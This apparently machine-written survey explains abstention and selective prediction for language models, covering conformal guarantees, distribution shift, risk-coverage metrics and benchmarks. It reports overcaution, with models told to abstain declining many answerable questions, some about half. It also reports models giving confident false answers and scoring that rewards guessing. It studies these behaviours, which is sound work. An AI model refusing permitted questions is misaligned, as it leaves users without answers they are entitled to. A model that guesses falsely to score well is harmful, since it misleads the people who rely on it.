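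A limit on misses at each step may be weak for a whole task. If a task has ten steps, each with a 1% miss rate, up to 10% of tasks could include a miss. The designer can instead calibrate on whole tasks, giving each task the highest score among its steps.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2024) deals with free-text answers. The system samples several responses to a question, uses the same language model to rate their similarity, and abstains if they agree too little. Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that the expected share of all questions that get a hallucinated answer stays below a chosen limit.

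Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues count an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer is above a second threshold, which they also calibrate. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) shows how to set both thresholds with one calibration set. If the similarity test wrongly accepts answers to 4% of questions, a 5% limit on the hallucinations it detects allows a true rate of up to 9%.

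Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report that the method kept hallucinations within the limit on several question-answering datasets. On Temporal Sequences, which has long responses, it abstained significantly less than methods that use scores based on word probabilities. On TriviaQA, which has short responses, it did about as well as they did. If the model repeats the same error in every sample on 8% of questions and the limit is 5%, no threshold can separate those errors from unanimous right answers, so the system has to abstain on everything.

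Long answers often contain both true and false claims. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) removes doubtful claims instead of rejecting the whole answer. The system gives each claim a confidence score and keeps only those at or above a threshold. A claim counts as correct if the reference facts imply it.

For each calibration answer, the designer finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. If an answer has true claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and a false one with 0.6, that threshold is just above 0.6, which also removes the true claim with a score of 0.5. With 99 calibration answers and a 10% limit on the chance of leaving in a false claim, the system uses the 90th smallest of these thresholds. A new answer then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims after filtering, though it may have lost many true claims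 or be empty.

Mohri and Hashimoto caution that this probability is an average over all tasks and users in the calibration data, so it may be much lower for some of them. They add that a drastic change in the inputs may invalidate it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to chains of reasoning, where filtering claims independently isn't enough because a true step may make no sense without an earlier step that the filter removed.

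### Why no single input gets its own guarantee

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. Ranges that are right for 95% of patients on average could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time for older patients. Patients would prefer a 95% guarantee for people with their own age, family history and symptoms.

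No useful method can provide a guarantee for each individual input without assumptions about the data. If inputs vary continuously, the calibration data almost certainly contain no case identical to the new one, so they can't rule out that its outcome is completely different from the outcomes for similar inputs. Barber and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that any method with such a guarantee must give ranges of infinite average length for almost every input. With two labels and a miss rate of 10%, by the same reasoning, each label must be in the set at least 90% of the time. Both labels are then in it at least 80% of the time, so the system abstains that often on even the easiest inputs. A KWIK learner can guarantee each answer because its hypothesis class excludes such sudden exceptions.

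Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, that the ranges be right 95% of the time in every group that includes at least 10% of patients. Ranges that are right 99.5% of the time overall meet it, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they affect at most 5% of its members. But ranges this reliable are usually very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee the requirement with substantially narrower ones.

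A designer can get a guarantee for each group defined in advance, such as an age band, by running split conformal prediction separately in each group. Every group then needs enough calibration cases of its own. A similar method gives a separate guarantee for each true label, for example a miss rate of at most 5% both for patients with cancer and for those without. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) discusses overlapping groups, and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applies group-specific guarantees to language models that abstain.

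### When new cases come from a different source

Under covariate shift, the designer can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method in 2019. The weight of an input is its probability density in the new distribution divided by its density in the old one. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a system for MRI scans that was calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults, although only 5% of its patients are infants. Each infant's scan gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each adult's gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

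The cut-off is the lowest score for which calibration cases scoring at or below it have at least 90% of the total weight, which includes the new input's weight. If the new input has more than 10% of the total weight, no score is high enough, so the set contains every label and the system abstains. With 99 calibration cases of weight 1, this happens for any input with a weight above 11.

With the correct weights, the sets again contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average over the new distribution. But the designer has to know the ratio of the two densities, and every kind of new input must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data. Uneven weights also make the calibration data less informative. In the MRI example, 1,000 weighted scans provide about as much information as 550 equally weighted ones. The PQ learners described earlier don't need the ratio, but they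 need a suitable hypothesis class and a batch of test inputs.

When the source changes gradually, in the inputs or in the labelling rule, the designer can give more weight to recent cases. Barber and colleagues showed how much the guarantee can weaken. Let εᵢ be the total variation distance between the distribution of calibration case i and that of the new case, and let w̃ᵢ be the weight of case i as a share of the total. The probability that the set contains the true label is then at least

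1 − α − 2 Σ w̃ᵢεᵢ

Suppose the distance grows by 0.0001 with each case. With 1,000 equally weighted cases, the average distance is about 0.05, so a guarantee of 90% falls to 80%. If the designer uses only the latest 200 cases, the guarantee falls to 88%, but the cut-off is less precise because it depends on fewer scores. In practice nobody knows the distances exactly. Angelopoulos and Bates used a window of recent cases to predict temperatures. The method recovered quickly after an abrupt change in the data, but they could not calculate a formal bound for the method.

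In 2021, Gibbs and Candès proposed adjusting the permitted miss rate after every round. If the target is α and the rate in round t is αₜ, the next rate is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the rate by 0.45 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05. If the rate falls below zero, the set contains every label and can't miss, so the rate rises again. If it goes above one, the set is empty and must miss. The rate therefore never moves far outside the range from 0 to 1, so misses and hits must nearly balance. Starting from a rate of 10%, the average miss rate over 10,000 rounds is within 1.8 percentage points of the target, even if an adversary chooses every input and label.

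However, the guarantee covers only the long-run average miss rate, so a user learns little from it about the next answer. A system that returns every possible label in nine rounds out of ten and a single wrong label in the tenth has a miss rate of 10%. If it abstains whenever the set contains several labels, every answer it gives is wrong. The method also requires the true label after every round, including rounds in which the system abstains.

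For regression, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out that prediction intervals may become too wide under a shift to inform a decision, so engineers also need a reliable rule for abstaining. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) bounds selective risk while the system is running. It requests labels for randomly chosen inputs from a recent window and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the error rate among the system's answers in that window. The bound is valid whenever someone checks it, regardless of how many labels the system has requested by then. The method needs a continuing supply of labels, and if the source changes again, the bound for the last window may not apply to the next answer.

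## Testing whether a system abstains in the right places

An abstaining system can fail by answering wrongly or by declining cases it would have got right. Each confidence threshold gives only one trade-off between these failures, so testers usually compare systems across all thresholds. They sort the test cases by the system's confidence, then let it answer only the most confident case, then the two most confident, and so on. Plotting selective risk against coverage at each step gives the *risk–coverage curve*.

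Suppose two systems take the same test of ten cases. System P gets six right, and its four errors are its four least confident answers. System Q gets nine right, but its one error is its most confident answer.

| Cases answered | P: wrong answers | P: selective risk | Q: wrong answers | Q: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 33% |
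| 4 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | 1 | 14% | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 3 | 33% | 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 1 | 10% |

The *area under the risk–coverage curve* (AURC) is the average risk over all these steps, 11.3% for P and 29.3% for Q. Lower is better, so P scores better even though it makes four times as many errors when both systems answer all ten cases. A designer who can decline four cases in ten should choose P, but one who needs at least eight answered should choose Q.

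The AURC depends heavily on the most confident errors. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) rewrites it as a weighted error rate in which each error has weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with lower confidence. An error at the 99th percentile of confidence has a weight of 4.6, compared with 0.7 at the median. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes dividing the number of wrong answers by all test cases instead of only those answered. P and Q tie on that measure because each averages one wrong answer per ten cases.

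### Ranking, calibration and accuracy

For a large test set, the area under this alternative curve (AUGRC) depends on only two quantities:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Here a is the accuracy when the system answers everything, and AUROC again measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A system with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 has an area of 0.036, and so does one with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.66. Reporting only the area hides the fact that the first system is better at identifying its own errors, while the second makes fewer of them.

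Neither area measures *calibration*, which is whether stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. Suppose system R states 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to withhold. System S is also right 80% of the time, but it states 99% confidence in each right answer and 98% in each wrong one. A threshold of 98.5%, set on held-out data, would let through all its right answers and no wrong ones. But a user who takes the stated confidence literally and sets the threshold at 90% will get every wrong answer too.

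The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), combines the two properties. It is 0.16 for R and 0.19 for S, so R scores better even though it can't separate its errors from its right answers. A tester therefore needs to report accuracy, ranking and calibration separately, along with risk and coverage at the threshold the system will use.

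### How many error-free answers a claim needs

Suppose a designer fixes the threshold before the test, and the system then answers 299 cases without an error. If its true error rate were 1% or more, the chance of this would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. The test therefore supports an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, the number of error-free answers needed is about 3 divided by the error rate, which is 2,995 for one error in a thousand and about three million for one in a million. If the system makes one error, supporting the 1% claim takes 473 answers instead of 299.

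Only answered cases count, so a system that answers a fifth of its inputs needs about 1,500 test cases to produce 299 answers. Like the guarantees from calibration data, the result applies only to inputs from the same source as the test cases.

If a second language model grades the answers and accepts one in ten of the wrong ones, it takes correspondingly more answers without a detected error to support the same claim.

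### Why ordinary scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models report the share of questions answered correctly, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Even a blind guess scores better on average, since a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of matching someone's birthday and a random choice among four options has a 1 in 4 chance of being right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that developers also use some benchmarks as a source of rewards in training, where the same scoring directly rewards the model for guessing.

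Models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how often they give false answers instead of abstaining. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of questions. Llama gave false answers to 30% and declined to answer most of the rest, while Gemma gave false answers to almost 59%.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

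p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − t. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with a 95% chance of being right earns half a point on average, and one with an 80% chance loses a full point.

Unlike most earlier tests of language models, the proposal states the penalty in the question and applies it to established benchmarks. Stating the penalty lets one model do well at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. Without that information, the model has to settle on one level of caution, and no single level is best for every penalty. However, users rarely state a confidence target, so a model that follows one in a test may still be too cautious, or not cautious enough, for the stakes of an ordinary request.

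### Frontier models on questions with a penalty

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They tested four models from 2025 with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it finds the answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores without and then with the safeguard.

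| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced every model's errors and improved every score under the stated penalty, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it in all four cases.

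The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always returned "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right, although the instructions were to answer only when more than 90% confident.

A later model may have the same weakness. The blog Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, set an accuracy record of 57% on the AA-Omniscience knowledge test, but gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten when it lacked the knowledge. This is a second-hand account of figures from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, and so weaker evidence than the SimpleQA experiment.

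### Questions that have no answer

SimpleQA questions all have answers, which the model may or may not know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also includes questions that nobody could answer as asked, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight, which the user hasn't mentioned. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 questions, including some with false premises, unknown answers or outdated information. For three of the datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues took ordinary maths and science problems and deleted the context needed to solve them.

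AbstentionBench tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, mainly on *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of known unknowns to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference to recall, even between the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and recall fell by 24% on average. It fell even on maths and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate on solvable problems. Raising the reasoning limit of one of them from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate but did not raise its recall. The models often invented the missing information, and sometimes they expressed doubt while reasoning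 but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain when a problem is unsolvable.

A language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it was right for 88% of a hand-checked sample. That is accurate enough to reveal large differences between models, but not to certify a low error rate.

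### Instructions that produce too many refusals

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall with little increase in needless abstentions. The drawbacks were larger in other tests. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain eliminated false answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both then declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. On *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of all questions.

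A high abstention rate also doesn't show that a model is adjusting to the stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on questions with a stated confidence target. At a target of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without the line, some models declined a question at one target but answered it at a stricter one, which no consistent estimate of their accuracy could justify.

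Many of the abstentions were unnecessary. At a target of 50%, the models with the added line answered only 7% of questions. Moon also asked each model how likely its answer was to be right, corrected these estimates using labelled questions, and applied the threshold outside the model. This system answered 46% of the same questions with 71% accuracy. But when Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at a target of 75%, the system did worse than one that always abstains.

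### Training a model to abstain

Ordinary training after the first stage can change how often a model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues compared published intermediate versions of the model Tülu 3. Training the model to imitate good replies and learn from human preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention.

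Moon trained one of the small models directly on the decision to answer or abstain, with targets of 50% and 90%. At an unseen target of 30%, it should have answered more often than at 50%, but it answered 17% of questions instead of 31%. At 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but over 93% when Moon added a request to keep replies to a few words. Training on four targets made the model answer less as the target rose, but the same request still undid its caution. The failure isn't universal, because a second model Moon trained did better at the unseen 75% target than it would have by always abstaining.

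Training a separate component to decide which answers to release may be easier than training the model itself to abstain. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B, with confidence targets of 65% and 85% that the training hadn't used. Reinforcement learning on the model's own decisions gave no consistent gains. The separate selector learned from 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, it raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5% on new questions from the same source, TriviaQA.

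On NQ-Open, a different question set, the selector still beat the filter but scored below a system that always abstains. This result and Moon's transfer test suggest that testers should include questions from a source not used in training or calibration. Both studies used fairly small models and short factual questions, so larger models with more training may generalise better.

### Accuracy gaps between groups

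Average results can also conceal a group of people for whom abstention makes matters worse. Take 1,000 invented cases, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority:

| | Right, all cases answered | Right, after raising the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 810 of 900 (90%) | 686 of 700 (98%) |
| Minority | 60 of 100 (60%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Everyone | 870 of 1,000 (87%) | 711 of 750 (95%) |

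The higher threshold improves overall accuracy by eight points, but the gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 48, and the answers for the minority become less accurate. This happens when the system assigns higher confidence to its wrong answers for the minority than to its right ones. A shortcut such as judging tanks by brightness can cause this, because it gives wrong answers with high confidence wherever the usual pattern doesn't hold.

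Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, showed that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups while average accuracy improves, so a tester who doesn't check each group may miss the problem. They also found that abstention can work well if the groups have equal accuracy before the system abstains. Their remedy, described in the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), is group distributionally robust optimization, a training method that minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss.

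Even if the system's answers were equally accurate for both groups, coverage would still differ. In the example, the system answers 78% of the majority's cases and 50% of the minority's, so the minority more often has to wait for a person. A tester should therefore report both accuracy and coverage for each group. Small groups require large tests. If a group accounts for 2% of the answers, a random test needs about 15,000 answered cases to include 299 from that group.
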